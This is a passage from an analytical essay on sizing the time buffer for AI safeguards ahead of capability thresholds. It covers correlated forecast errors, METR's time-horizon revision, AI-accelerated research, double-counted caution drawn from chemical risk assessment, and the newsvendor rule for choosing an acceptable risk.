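The pooling rule drops cross terms such as 2E₁E₂, which average to zero when the errors are independent. In general, 2E₁E₂ averages to 2ρσ₁σ₂, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two errors. Putting the cross terms back gives

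M = √(ΣMᵢ² + 2Σρᵢⱼ MᵢMⱼ)

The second sum includes each pair of sources once. In the 4, 4 and 7 month example, the squares add up to 81, and the products for the three pairs add up to 4 × 4 + 4 × 7 + 4 × 7 = 72. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, the buffer is √(81 + 144ρ) months.

| Correlation between every pair | Buffer for a 5% risk | Chance that 9 months is too short |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 6.7 months | 1.4% |
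| 0 | 9 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 10.8 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 12.4 | 12% |
| 0.75 | 13.7 | 14% |
| 1 | 15 | 16% |

When every ρ is 1, the expression under the root is the square of 4 + 4 + 7, so the formula gives 15 months. Adding the margins in full therefore amounts to assuming that the errors are perfectly correlated. At ρ = 0.5, keeping the 9-month buffer leaves a planner with more than twice the intended risk, while adding the margins in full leaves a risk of about 2%.

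Negative correlation shrinks the buffer, because an error that brings the crossing forward tends to come with one that delays it. But three errors can't all have strong negative correlations with one another. If the first and third both move opposite to the second, they tend to move together. The lowest correlation that all three pairs can share is −0.5, which would give a buffer of 3 months. High correlations also limit which values are possible. If input uncertainty has a correlation of 0.9 with both evaluation noise and model error, those two must have a correlation of at least 0.62. A planner who guesses each correlation separately can easily choose an impossible combination.

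Insurers that use the standard method under the EU's 2009 Solvency II directive already apply this formula. They calculate the capital they need for each kind of risk, then combine the amounts using a table of correlations printed in the directive. The table covers five main risks: market, default, life, health and non-life. Of the ten pairs, seven have a correlation of 0.25, one has 0.5 and two have zero. A regulator could copy this procedure for AI forecasts, though the values themselves wouldn't apply. Publishing one table for all companies would prevent them from shortening their buffers by picking favourable correlations.

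### Errors that all AI models share

The clearest evidence that errors in AI forecasting are correlated comes from Kwa and colleagues, who described a measurement error that all models share. An easy set of tasks lengthens every model's horizon, because tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for AI. Models also tend to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73.

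A shared error does little harm to the trend. The growth between two models is the difference between their horizons on a logarithmic scale, and the variance of a difference is

σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

The variance of a difference subtracts the correlation term, so positively correlated errors partly cancel. If both errors have a standard deviation of σ and their correlation is 0.8 (an illustrative figure), the error in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.63σ, compared with 1.41σ for independent errors. The slope is therefore more certain than any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues' 95% interval for the doubling time was only about 19% either side of 207 days.

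The same correlation makes the level harder to estimate. Averaging the errors of ten models would cut the standard deviation to 0.32σ if the errors were independent, but only to 0.91σ at a correlation of 0.8. Testing more models on the same tasks therefore does little to show whether the tasks are too easy.

An error that all models share moves the starting point of the forecast but leaves the doubling time almost unchanged, which supports pooling the two buffers. An error in one model's horizon can affect both the starting point and the doubling time. Forecasters estimate the doubling time from a line fitted through the same horizons, and the newest model strongly affects the slope because it is at the end of the line. If its measured horizon is too short, the planner starts too low and also fits a line that is too flat. Both errors make the crossing come earlier than forecast.

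The standard formula for fitting a line gives a correlation of 0.48 between the newest model's error and the error in the slope, assuming 11 evenly spaced models with independent errors of equal size. If an error shared by all the models accounts for three quarters of each model's error variance, the correlation falls to 0.24. So evaluation noise can affect the forecasting rule even if nothing unusual happens to AI progress.

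### The January 2026 revision

METR's Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, shows how changing the tasks affects a forecast. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the suite | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Doubling time since 2023 (95% interval) | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| GPT-5's time horizon | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
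| Horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |

Before the revision, a threshold five doublings beyond GPT-5's original horizon, or about 74 hours, was 825 days away at 165 days per doubling. The revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, which left 4.37 doublings at 131 days each, or 572 days. The crossing moved 253 days earlier, about 170 days because of the slope and 83 because of the level. A planner who had pooled margins of 170 and 83 days would have had a buffer of 189 days, about two months too short.

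A single revision cannot prove that the errors are correlated, since independent errors can also shift in the same direction by chance. The way this revision happened is stronger evidence. The same new tasks lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised those of newer models, which made the trend line both steeper and higher at its end. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

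GPT-5 also had the largest rise of any model METR re-estimated. Claude Opus 4.5 rose by only 11%, equivalent to about 20 days. A planner who started from that model would have faced a total shift of 190 days, compared with 171 from pooling.

The new doubling time of 131 days was close to the old interval's lower bound of 129 days. METR pointed out that this interval describes how the estimate could vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites overlap substantially. A partial change of tasks would normally move the estimate less than a complete one. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had to keep the old estimates for the earliest models.

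METR changed its testing software in the same revision. On the old tasks, the new software lowered the horizons of three models and raised those of two, so these errors had no common direction and are much better suited to pooling than errors that share one.

The longest tasks remain a source of shared error. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and estimated the rest. If most of those estimates are too short, the newest models' horizons would be underestimated. Older models' horizons would barely change, because those models fail the longest tasks whatever their listed length, so the trend would also be too flat. Both errors would again make the crossing come earlier than forecast.

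### AI research as a common cause

AI's own research work could connect all three errors. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which increases the total research effort, which produces more capable AI. If today's models are better than their test results suggest, they are probably doing more research than the planner thinks, so an important input is larger than projected. If the loop is strong enough, each doubling also takes less time than the last, and a forecasting rule with a constant doubling time no longer holds. All three errors make the crossing come earlier than forecast.

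METR's assessment of Anthropic gives this link some support. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The estimated speed-up fell from about 2 times to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

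Doubling the pace of progress would take a very large increase in research labour. Cotra defined effective compute as training compute multiplied by improvements in algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour, so labour must increase 4 to 9 times. Cotra then raised the estimate to about 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

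The square root weakens the link between the errors. If AI supplies four times as much research labour as the planner expected, algorithms improve only twice as fast, and total progress speeds up by less than a factor of two. A shortage of computing power for experiments could weaken the link further. Davidson thought the doubling at Anthropic ruled out the strongest claims about such bottlenecks, but not the possibility that they appear later.

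In a rival explanation, AI labour plays little part. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the research group's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, later argued that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. The rate of progress of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, in late 2025. On this account, each company sped up once, when it adopted the new training method at scale, and then progressed at a steady rate.

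If nostalgebraist is right, the planner missed one change in an input, and a constant doubling time works again once the planner updates it. If AI labour is the main cause, it can keep shortening the doubling time. Both explanations may be partly true, since METR also gave other factors a larger role than AI labour in late 2025. METR's estimate deserves more weight for 2026 because METR saw internal data, but the estimate was tentative.

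Agreement between benchmarks doesn't show that their errors are independent. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. If reinforcement learning improves test scores more than real work, all the scores could be too high for the same reason. Measures that test different things are more useful as checks. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* was that Anthropic's version of the index has more coding and agentic tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on difficult mathematics.

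### The faster fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures progress without using any tasks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that developers calculate the loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token (a word or part of a word) and averaging the results. A lower loss means the model predicts text better.

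In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss record for 13 models in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The models were tested on code that OpenAI had held out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

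This doesn't mean that time horizons now double seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-5, released between them, has a time horizon about 60 times GPT-4's. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, which the loss doesn't measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, made the same point about reinforcement learning when publishing Anthropic's loss curve in December. Mowshowitz also mentioned a concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, but doubted it.

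The jump in 2026 may have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of human research at once and used spare computing power it already had. gw did not claim this was definitely true, but considered it the default explanation unless a better one is found.

Both explanations involve correlated errors, but they differ in which errors are correlated. In gw's account, computing power and algorithms improved at the same time. Both belong to input uncertainty, and a planner who had known about these improvements could have predicted the jump. The planner needs a wide enough margin for inputs but can still pool it with the other margins. If AI labour caused the jump, the forecasting rule would also be wrong, and the planner would need to allow for correlation between input uncertainty and model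 error. If only that pair is correlated, with ρ = 0.5, the buffer is 10.4 months.

A planner who splits input uncertainty into computing power and algorithms should be careful about pooling the two parts. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements become more valuable as training runs grow. In a made-up example, one technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. An unexpected increase in computing power would then also bring an unexpected gain from algorithms.

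Errors in measuring past progress can have the opposite relationship. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. It reports that relaxing some assumptions could change estimates of this progress by close to a factor of ten. But a forecaster who overestimates how much compute a new model used will underestimate the efficiency of its algorithms, and vice versa. Suppose a forecaster attributes a ninefold increase in effective compute to three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, when the true figures are 4.5 and 2. The errors cancel because the total is still nine, and they matter only if computing power and algorithms stop growing at their old rates.

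Correlations between errors can also change sign. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a forecaster with separate predictions for pretraining and later training could easily have overestimated one and underestimated the other, so that the errors offset each other. In 2026 pretraining began improving again, and the forecaster could no longer count on this. A correlation estimated from the earlier years would have been a poor guide to the later ones.

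### Choosing a correlation with few data points

Suppose a planner had ten past forecasts with known errors, and two kinds of error had a correlation of 0.5 in that sample. The usual 95% interval for the true correlation would run from −0.19 to 0.86. Applying that range to all three pairs of errors would give a buffer of anywhere from 7.3 to 14.3 months. Estimating the correlation to within about 0.1 would take roughly 220 forecasts, and a planner is unlikely to have even ten for model error.

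Kwa and colleagues calculated their error bars by redrawing the task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times. Each redraw gives both a horizon for the newest model and a doubling time, so the planner can calculate from existing data the correlation that evaluation noise creates between them. This correlation includes the newest model's effect on the trend line, but it doesn't account for errors that affect all the long tasks, and it gives no information about future inputs.

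Another approach is to estimate how much a common cause contributes to each error. Suppose the planner learned exactly how much AI will speed up AI research. What share of the variance in each error would disappear? If that is the only link between two errors, their correlation is the square root of the product of the two shares. Half of each gives 0.5, while a quarter of one and half of the other gives 0.35. These shares are still guesses, but the planner can argue for them from evidence such as METR's 80% estimate, which a bare correlation does not allow. (The 80% is a share of the speed-up and can't go straight into the formula.)

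If even that is too hard, the planner can group the sources by common cause, add the margins within each group, then pool the group totals. Nuclear engineers do the same with errors that affect each other.

| Errors with a common cause | Calculation | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| None | √(4² + 4² + 7²) | 9 months |
| Evaluation noise and input uncertainty | √((4 + 4)² + 7²) | 10.6 |
| Input uncertainty and model error | √(4² + (4 + 7)²) | 11.7 |
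| All three | 4 + 4 + 7 | 15 |

The evidence on AI research best supports grouping input uncertainty with model error, which gives a buffer of 11.7 months. This treats the two as perfectly correlated, which is probably too cautious, but it also assumes that neither is correlated with evaluation noise. A planner who thinks the full feedback loop is already strong has a reason to use 15 months.

Treating the common cause as a separate source can be better still. Suppose the future speed-up from AI research accounts for half the variance in each of input uncertainty and model error. Its margin is 2.8 months from input uncertainty plus 4.9 from model error, or 7.8 months after rounding. The remaining margins for those two sources are 2.8 and 4.9 months. Pooling these three margins with the 4 months for evaluation noise gives 10.4 months, the same result as assuming a correlation of 0.5 between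 input uncertainty and model error.

The advantage is that the planner can update this source separately. If the exact speed-up became known, the planner would include it in the central forecast and cut the buffer to 7 months. METR's assessment of Anthropic is a start, but its estimates vary widely with the method and describe a speed-up that has already happened.

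## Whether caution has been counted twice

Planners have a reason to lengthen the buffer when errors are correlated, and a reason to shorten it when caution has been counted twice. Double counting occurs when someone has already allowed for an uncertainty and the planner then includes another margin for it. This can happen because the central forecast is already conservative, because the listed sources of uncertainty overlap, or because teams pad the figures they give one another.

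### A cautious central forecast

Suppose the forecasters move the central forecast three months earlier to be safe, and the planner then subtracts the usual buffer. The total buffer, measured from the true midpoint, is now 12 months if the margins are pooled, or 18 months if they are added in full. With pooling, the probability of a miss falls from 5% to 1.4% without anyone having decided that it should.

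Pooling does not shrink these three months, because they are built into the date and not included under the square root. If the forecasters had instead listed a new independent source of error with a three-month margin, the pooled buffer would have grown only from 9 to 9.5 months.

The forecasters may have given an early date without meaning to be cautious. In this example, there is a 29% chance that the crossing comes before a date set three months early. Forecasters may well give a date like that if they are asked when a capability "could" arrive, instead of when it is as likely as not to have arrived.

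Choosing a fast trend can have the same effect. Using a doubling time of 89 days instead of 131 shortens the forecast from 21 months to 14, but the 7-month margin for model error is already meant to cover that possibility. A planner who uses the faster trend and keeps the margin has 16 months of caution if the margins are pooled and 22 if they are added. Dropping the model-error margin leaves 12.7 months, with 7 from the faster trend and 5.7 from pooling the other two sources.

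This correction applies only if the planner chose the faster trend out of caution. A planner who thinks 89 days is the best estimate still needs to add a margin in case progress is even faster.

### Overlapping sources

A planner might set the margin for model error by comparing past forecasts with what happened. Those misses reflect every error in the forecasts, including any mistake in measuring the models they started from. If the 7-month margin for model error already covers the 4 months of evaluation noise, a planner who includes both counts the noise twice.

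The variances of independent errors add, so the planner can remove the overlap by subtracting squares:

separate model error = √(7² − 4²) = √33 ≈ 5.7 months

The buffer then falls from 9 to 8.1 months with pooling, and from 15 to 13.7 with adding.

Past misses probably include the 4 months of input uncertainty too. Removing that as well leaves 4.1 months for model error. The three margins then pool to exactly 7 months, the figure the planner started with, because a record of complete misses already measures the total error.

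The subtraction assumes that all the margins have the same chance of being too small and the old forecasts looked about as far ahead as the new one. It also assumes that the tests were as noisy then as they are now. METR's measurements have become noisier, so past misses may contain less than 4 months of evaluation noise, in which case subtracting all 4 months would remove too much.

The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (JCGM, 2008) warns against this kind of double counting. Suppose a laboratory weighs an object every day in a room whose temperature varies. The scatter in the results already includes the effect of temperature. The laboratory should add a separate temperature allowance from a handbook only to the extent that the scatter doesn't already include it.

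For an AI forecast, the correction may be smaller than the uncertainty in the margin. JCGM calculates that a standard deviation estimated from five normally distributed observations typically misses the true value by about 36%. If the planner had only five past misses, the 7 months could easily be anything from 4.5 to 9.5. The pooled buffer would then be between 6 and 10.3 months after the planner subtracts the evaluation noise, while the subtraction changed it by only 0.9 months.

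The mistake is more serious when a whole source appears twice. One team might list "wrong growth curve" and "unexpected acceleration" separately and allow 7 months for each, even though both describe the same possible error. The buffer would then be 11.4 months with pooling and 22 with adding. Pooling reduces the overcount but doesn't remove it, because the formula treats the two entries as independent errors that could cancel.

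### Padding at each handover

Suppose one team tests the models, a second turns the results into dates and a third plans the safeguards. Each team adds 25% to every margin it handles. After three teams, each margin is 1.25³ = 1.95 times its original size, so the margins of 4, 4 and 7 months become 7.8, 7.8 and 13.7 months. The total is 17.6 months if they are pooled and 29.3 months if they are added.

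The pooled buffer is now longer than the 15 months the planner would have got by adding the original margins. Pooling still makes the total 40% smaller than adding does, as it did before the padding. It reduces padding no more than it reduces real uncertainty, so it doesn't protect the planner against teams that pad.

Software managers know this problem well. Zuber (2012), in *For More Accurate Software Estimates, Avoid Hidden Risk Buffers*, distinguishes padding, which an estimator adds without disclosing it, from a contingency reserve, which managers can see and approve. Many small pads add up to a large one that nobody can trace to a particular risk. Zuber's employer sells a tool for estimating whole projects at once, but this point doesn't depend on the tool.

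Goldratt based critical chain scheduling on the idea that task estimates contain hidden safety margins. According to Herroelen and Leus, the method's supporters claim that ordinary estimates have an 80 to 90% chance of being long enough, instead of 50%. The supporters also claim that projects waste much of this margin because people put off the work until the deadline is close or let it expand to fill the time allowed, so a task with a month to spare still finishes on its due date.

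Only part of this applies to AI lead times. Allowing more time for the crossing doesn't delay it, so hidden caution in the forecast still gives protection, though the planner doesn't know how much or what they are giving up for it. But hidden safety in the build time can disappear in the way Goldratt described.

The example's 12-month build could already include excess safety margin. Suppose it consists of three tasks in a row, each with a lean estimate of three months plus one month of safety. If the margins are independent, they pool to 1.7 months, and the build needs 10.7 months instead of 12. A planner who looked only at the timing buffer would miss this difference because it is in the build estimate.

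Cutting estimates has its own risks. Herroelen and Leus object that the theory behind critical chain scheduling provides no reliable way to measure how good a duration estimate is. A manager who assumes that every estimate contains safety will also cut those that contain none. Staff who expect the cut have a reason to pad more.

### Compounded conservatism in risk assessment

The longest argument about double-counted caution comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. Regulators estimate cancer risk by multiplying several uncertain quantities, such as how much of a chemical a factory emits, how much of it people take in, and how likely a given dose is to cause cancer. Nichols and Zeckhauser's *The Perils of Prudence* (1986) criticised US agencies for choosing a cautious value at nearly every step. If an agency multiplies five independent factors and uses double the expected value of each,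 its risk estimate is 32 times too high.

Real assessments can vary far more than that. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe an analysis of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, that tried two alternatives for each of three assumptions. The highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. Nobody could tell which combination was best, but the standard procedure was to choose the most cautious option for each assumption, which produced the highest estimate.

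Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, analysed this effect, also known as "creeping safety", for products of lognormal factors. The logarithms of these factors are normally distributed, and they add when the factors are multiplied. If three independent factors have logarithms with the same standard deviation, σ, and each factor is set at its 95th percentile, each logarithm is 1.645σ above its median and their sum is 4.935σ above its median. The standard deviation of the sum is √3 × σ, or 1.732σ. The logarithm of the product is therefore 4.935/1.732 = 2.85 standard deviations above its median, which puts the product at about its 99.8th percentile.

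| Factors set at their 95th percentile | Percentile of the product | Chance that the true value is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 5% |
| 2 | 99.0 | 1% |
| 3 | 99.8 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 99.99 | 0.01% |

Adding the planner's three margins in full is the same calculation, except that the margins are unequal and their sum falls at the 99.7th percentile. To get a 5% risk by adding, the planner would have to set each margin at about its 84th percentile. The margins would then be 2.4, 2.4 and 4.2 months, which add up to the same 9 months that pooling gives.

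Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compared two measures of the effect: the percentile that the cautious estimate actually reaches, and the ratio of that estimate to the value at the intended percentile. For the planner's 15 months, the percentile is 99.7 and the ratio is 15/9, or about 1.7. Cullen applied both to lognormal products and to five published simulations, and found that conservatism compounded dramatically in some cases but much less in others.

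Counting caution twice can have little effect when one factor is much more uncertain than the rest. For example, if one of three factors has ten times the spread of each of the others, setting all three at their 95th percentiles gives only the 97.5th percentile of the product. Strong correlation also limits the effect, so caution that looks excessive for independent errors may be right for errors with a shared cause.

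The dispute was sharpest over Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had decided that, after a clean-up, no more than 5 to 10% of the people who might be exposed should face a cancer risk above its goal. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, argued that the agency undermined this decision by instructing assessors to combine so many cautious assumptions that clean-ups would protect people far more than the goal required.

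Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997), in *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, measured the effect at 141 Superfund sites. The EPA's cautious inputs gave risk estimates 27 times as high as average inputs did. With average inputs, clean-up would have become optional at more than 40% of the sites that required it. Three inputs that are each three times too high are enough to produce a factor of 27 when multiplied together.

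A timing buffer is much less sensitive to whether errors are added or pooled than a safety factor for toxic chemicals is, because the buffer is measured in months, which track the logarithm of capability. Adding the errors instead of pooling them lengthens the buffer by six months, which is only a factor of 2.6 in the time horizon at 131 days per doubling. The mechanism is the same in both cases, but the ratios are much smaller for AI forecasts.

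JCGM argues that measurement experts usually can't say in which direction an uncertainty should err to be safe, since overstating it leads people to buy needlessly expensive instruments or discard good products. A planner with only one safeguard can say that starting early is safer, so a buffer that is too long may look harmless. But starting early is no longer safer when several safeguards compete for the same engineers.

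Nichols and Zeckhauser give a similar example with two chemicals. The first is twice as dangerous as the second, but an agency overestimates the first's risk by a factor of 2 and the second's by a factor of 10, so it controls the second more strictly. Hidden caution in schedules can cause the same mistake. Suppose a developer should start one safeguard within four months and another within eight. If hidden caution shortens the first deadline by one month and the second by six, the deadlines appear to be three and two months away, and the developer starts with the less urgent safeguard.

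When assessors don't disclose how much caution they have added, others may also try to guess the amount. Nichols and Zeckhauser warn that some policymakers will discount assessors' figures once they know the figures are inflated. A manager who suspects 50% padding when there is only 25%, and divides by 1.5, ends up with margins 17% too small.

### Margins that are too narrow

All of this assumes the original margins were right. There is good evidence that people tend to set margins too narrow, and if that happened here, padding might bring them closer to the right size.

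According to Scholz, Bender found in 1962 that when engineers asked production operators what tolerances they could hold, the operators usually gave about two thirds of the true spread. The true spread means three standard deviations either side of the average, so the operators were quoting about two, which covers roughly 95% of parts instead of 99.7%. Bender's factor of 1.5 comes from this difference.

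Scientists make the same mistake with their own measurements. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared historical measurements and recommended values of constants such as the speed of light with later results, and found that physicists' reported uncertainties were consistently too small. These physicists were careful specialists with good instruments, while an AI forecaster has no stable quantity to measure and no century of results to learn from.

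Even official safety factors may be less cautious than they look. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (2013) traces the origins of the standard factors and compares them with data on how much sensitivity to chemicals varies. It also warns of the opposite of double counting. If a factor barely covers the uncertainty about one chemical, it can't be relied on to cover the effects of mixtures too. A planner would make that mistake by dropping the 4-month margin for input uncertainty because the 7 months for model error seemed enough to cover both. The pooled buffer would fall to 8.1 months, and the miss probability would rise to 7%.

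Recent AI forecasts also seem to have had narrow margins of error. The AI Futures Project's simulations gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that then seems to have happened. METR's 2025 extrapolation left out the sources of most of its uncertainty.

Suppose the planner's experts, like Bender's operators, stated only two thirds of the correct margins. The correct margins would be 6, 6 and 10.5 months, and the risk of a miss with the 9-month buffer would be 14% instead of 5%. Multiplying the buffer by Bender's factor would lengthen it to 13.5 months and bring the risk back to 5%. Adding the stated margins in full would give a 15-month buffer and a 3.4% risk.

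Adding roughly corrects for the experts' overconfidence here, but only by coincidence. How much it lengthens the buffer depends on the number and sizes of the sources of error, not on how overconfident the experts are.

Padding and overconfidence can also occur together. In the next table, the figures of 4, 4 and 7 months include 25% padding, and the experts' figures before padding were only two thirds of the correct size.

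| What the planner corrects | Pooled buffer | Miss probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 months | 9% |
| The padding | 7.2 | 14% |
| The overconfidence | 13.5 | 2% |
| Both | 10.8 | 5% |

Removing only the padding makes the buffer worse than leaving everything as it was, so a planner who looks for hidden caution also has to check the width of the margins. The allowance for overconfidence can be counted twice too. If the experts apply Bender's factor to each margin and the planner applies it again to the total, the original 9 months become more than 20.

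### An audit of the buffer

*Aggregate Consumer Exposure and Risk Assessment in the EU* uses average values for most inputs when it combines exposures from several products, because adding up high estimates can grossly overstate the total "for statistical reasons alone". It also explains that chemical assessors often begin with deliberately cautious assumptions and refine them only if the result is a problem. A planner could likewise start by adding every margin in full, including any padding. If the latest start date is still years away, the planner can check for double counting later. In the example the date has already passed, so the planner needs to check now.

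The first step is to recover the central forecast without any added caution. The planner can ask the forecasters for the date by which they think the threshold is as likely as not to have been crossed, and whether anyone has moved that date since. This step also includes getting estimates of the build time without padding and listing any safety margin separately.

Next, the planner needs one list of all the teams' margins, showing what each margin covers and what evidence it came from. Two margins based on the same past misses probably overlap. A margin with no evidence behind it may be padding, or it may be an honest judgement about something nobody has measured, so the planner has to ask which it is.

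Each margin also needs a stated percentile, because the label "conservative" is too vague. According to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018), which explains the European Food Safety Authority's approach, how conservative a value is depends on the chance that the truth is worse and on how much worse it could be. With percentiles, the planner can convert all the margins to the same standard. JCGM does this by dividing each margin by the number of standard deviations that corresponds to its percentile, assuming a normal distribution unless there is a reason not to.

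Suppose three teams report the example's errors in three different ways.

| Source | Reported margin | Standard deviation | 5% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation noise | 4.8 months, from the top of a 95% interval | 4.8/1.96 = 2.4 | 4 months |
| Input uncertainty | 3.1 months, with a 10% chance of being too short | 3.1/1.28 = 2.4 | 4 |
| Model error | 9.9 months, with a 1% chance of being too short | 9.9/2.33 = 4.3 | 7 |

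Combining the reported figures directly would give 11.4 months with pooling or 17.8 with adding, and neither buffer would have a known risk. After conversion, the totals are the usual 9 and 15 months. Some margins can't be converted, such as one that a team describes only as "at least" 95% reliable. In that case, JCGM advises recalculating the uncertainty from the original information or making an independent estimate. The planner should also check the margins against the errors in any resolved forecasts, and widen those that the errors exceeded too often.

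The planner adds caution only at this point, and applies it once, to the total. JCGM accepts that users may multiply an uncertainty by a safety factor, as long as they start from a realistic figure, state the factor and make it easy to reverse. A planner who wanted a 1% risk instead of 5% would record "9 months × 1.41 = 12.7 months". Another team that needed the realistic figure for its own forecast could then divide by 1.41 to recover the 9 months.

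The record should also give the reason for the safety factor. If a planner has already grouped input uncertainty with model error because AI research could affect both, the resulting 11.7-month buffer accounts for that feedback loop. Raising the safety factor for the same reason would count the loop twice.

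## How much protection a one-time crossing needs

Manufacturers who pool tolerances expect a few assemblies not to fit, and they scrap them. A planner can't discard a failure this way, because AI crosses each capability threshold only once. If a safeguard is late, someone may already have stolen the model or used it to make a weapon. This seems like a good reason to distrust pooling, which engineers developed for long production runs.

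Walter Shewhart, a pioneer of statistical quality control, wrote that statisticians predict how a whole sequence of estimates will turn out and make no verifiable prediction about a single one (quoted in Leach, 1997, *Critical Chain Project Management Improves Project Performance*). If the crossing comes ten months early, nobody could tell whether the planner's 5% risk estimate was wrong or the planner was unlucky.

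But the objection is about how much risk to accept, and pooling doesn't determine that. The combining rule estimates how uncertain the crossing date is, which doesn't depend on how bad a miss would be. A planner who finds a 5% risk too high can still pool the errors and choose a longer buffer. A 1% risk requires 12.7 months, and a 0.1% risk requires 16.9 months, which is more than the 15 months from adding every margin in full.

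Adding also leaves some risk, about 0.3% if the errors are independent, but that figure depends on how many sources are on the list rather than on a decision about how much risk to accept. With two equal and independent sources, adding their 5% margins leaves a 1% risk, and with four it leaves 0.05%, although the harm from a late safeguard would be the same in both cases.

The objection applies more strongly to the inputs to the pooling formula. A factory that wrongly assumes errors are independent soon notices too many bad assemblies and can correct the mistake, but the planner may not find out until the crossing.

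### The newsvendor rule

Operations researchers have a standard rule for choosing the risk, named after a newspaper seller who has to buy stock before knowing how many customers will come. Baker and Trietsch (2019), in *Research Notes for Chapter 7*, trace the problem to a 1946 US Navy report, in which the seller pays 2 cents for each paper and charges 3. The seller loses 2 cents on each unsold paper, but only 1 cent of profit on each customer who comes after the papers run out. The seller therefore does best by stocking enough papers to meet all demand about a third of the time.

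The planner's costs are lopsided in the other direction. Suppose that each month a finished safeguard waits for the crossing costs 1 unit, and each month it is late costs k units. Let p be the miss probability, and consider making the buffer one day longer. If the safeguard would have been ready in time anyway, which has probability 1 − p, the extra day adds a day of waiting. If it would have been late, the extra day removes a day of lateness, which is worth k times as much. Lengthening the buffer therefore pays as long as

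p × k > 1 − p

The best buffer is the one at which the two sides are equal. That gives p = 1/(k + 1), so the buffer should be long enough with probability k/(k + 1). (For the newspaper seller, k is one half and the probability is one third.)

| Cost of a month late, k | Miss probability | Buffer if the errors are independent | Buffer if every correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 months | 0 months |
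| 9 | 10% | 7 | 9.6 |
| 19 | 5% | 9 | 12.4 |
| 99 | 1% | 12.7 | 17.5 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 16.9 | 23.2 |

The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from a planner's buffer how much worse they treat being late than being early. If the errors are independent, a planner who chooses 15 months is acting as if a month late were about 330 times as bad as a month early. The ratio falls to about 42 if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, and to 19 if the errors are perfectly correlated. So whether 15 months is very cautious or fairly ordinary depends on the correlations.

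The planner doesn't need to know k precisely, because with independent errors, any value between 50 and 200 gives a buffer of 11.3 to 14.1 months.

Averaged over all possible crossing dates, a 9-month buffer leaves the safeguard 3.5 days late. A 15-month buffer cuts that to a few hours but adds almost six months of waiting. If those were the only two choices, the longer buffer would be better when k is above about 54. But a planner with k = 54 would do better with an 11.5-month buffer than with either of them.

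Trietsch (2006) extended the newsvendor rule to projects with several buffers and showed that it still holds when the tasks are correlated. The planner can find the best buffers by simulation, even without being able to calculate the distribution of completion times. For a single crossing with 10,000 simulated dates and k = 99, the safeguard should be ready by the 100th earliest date.

### When the rule breaks down

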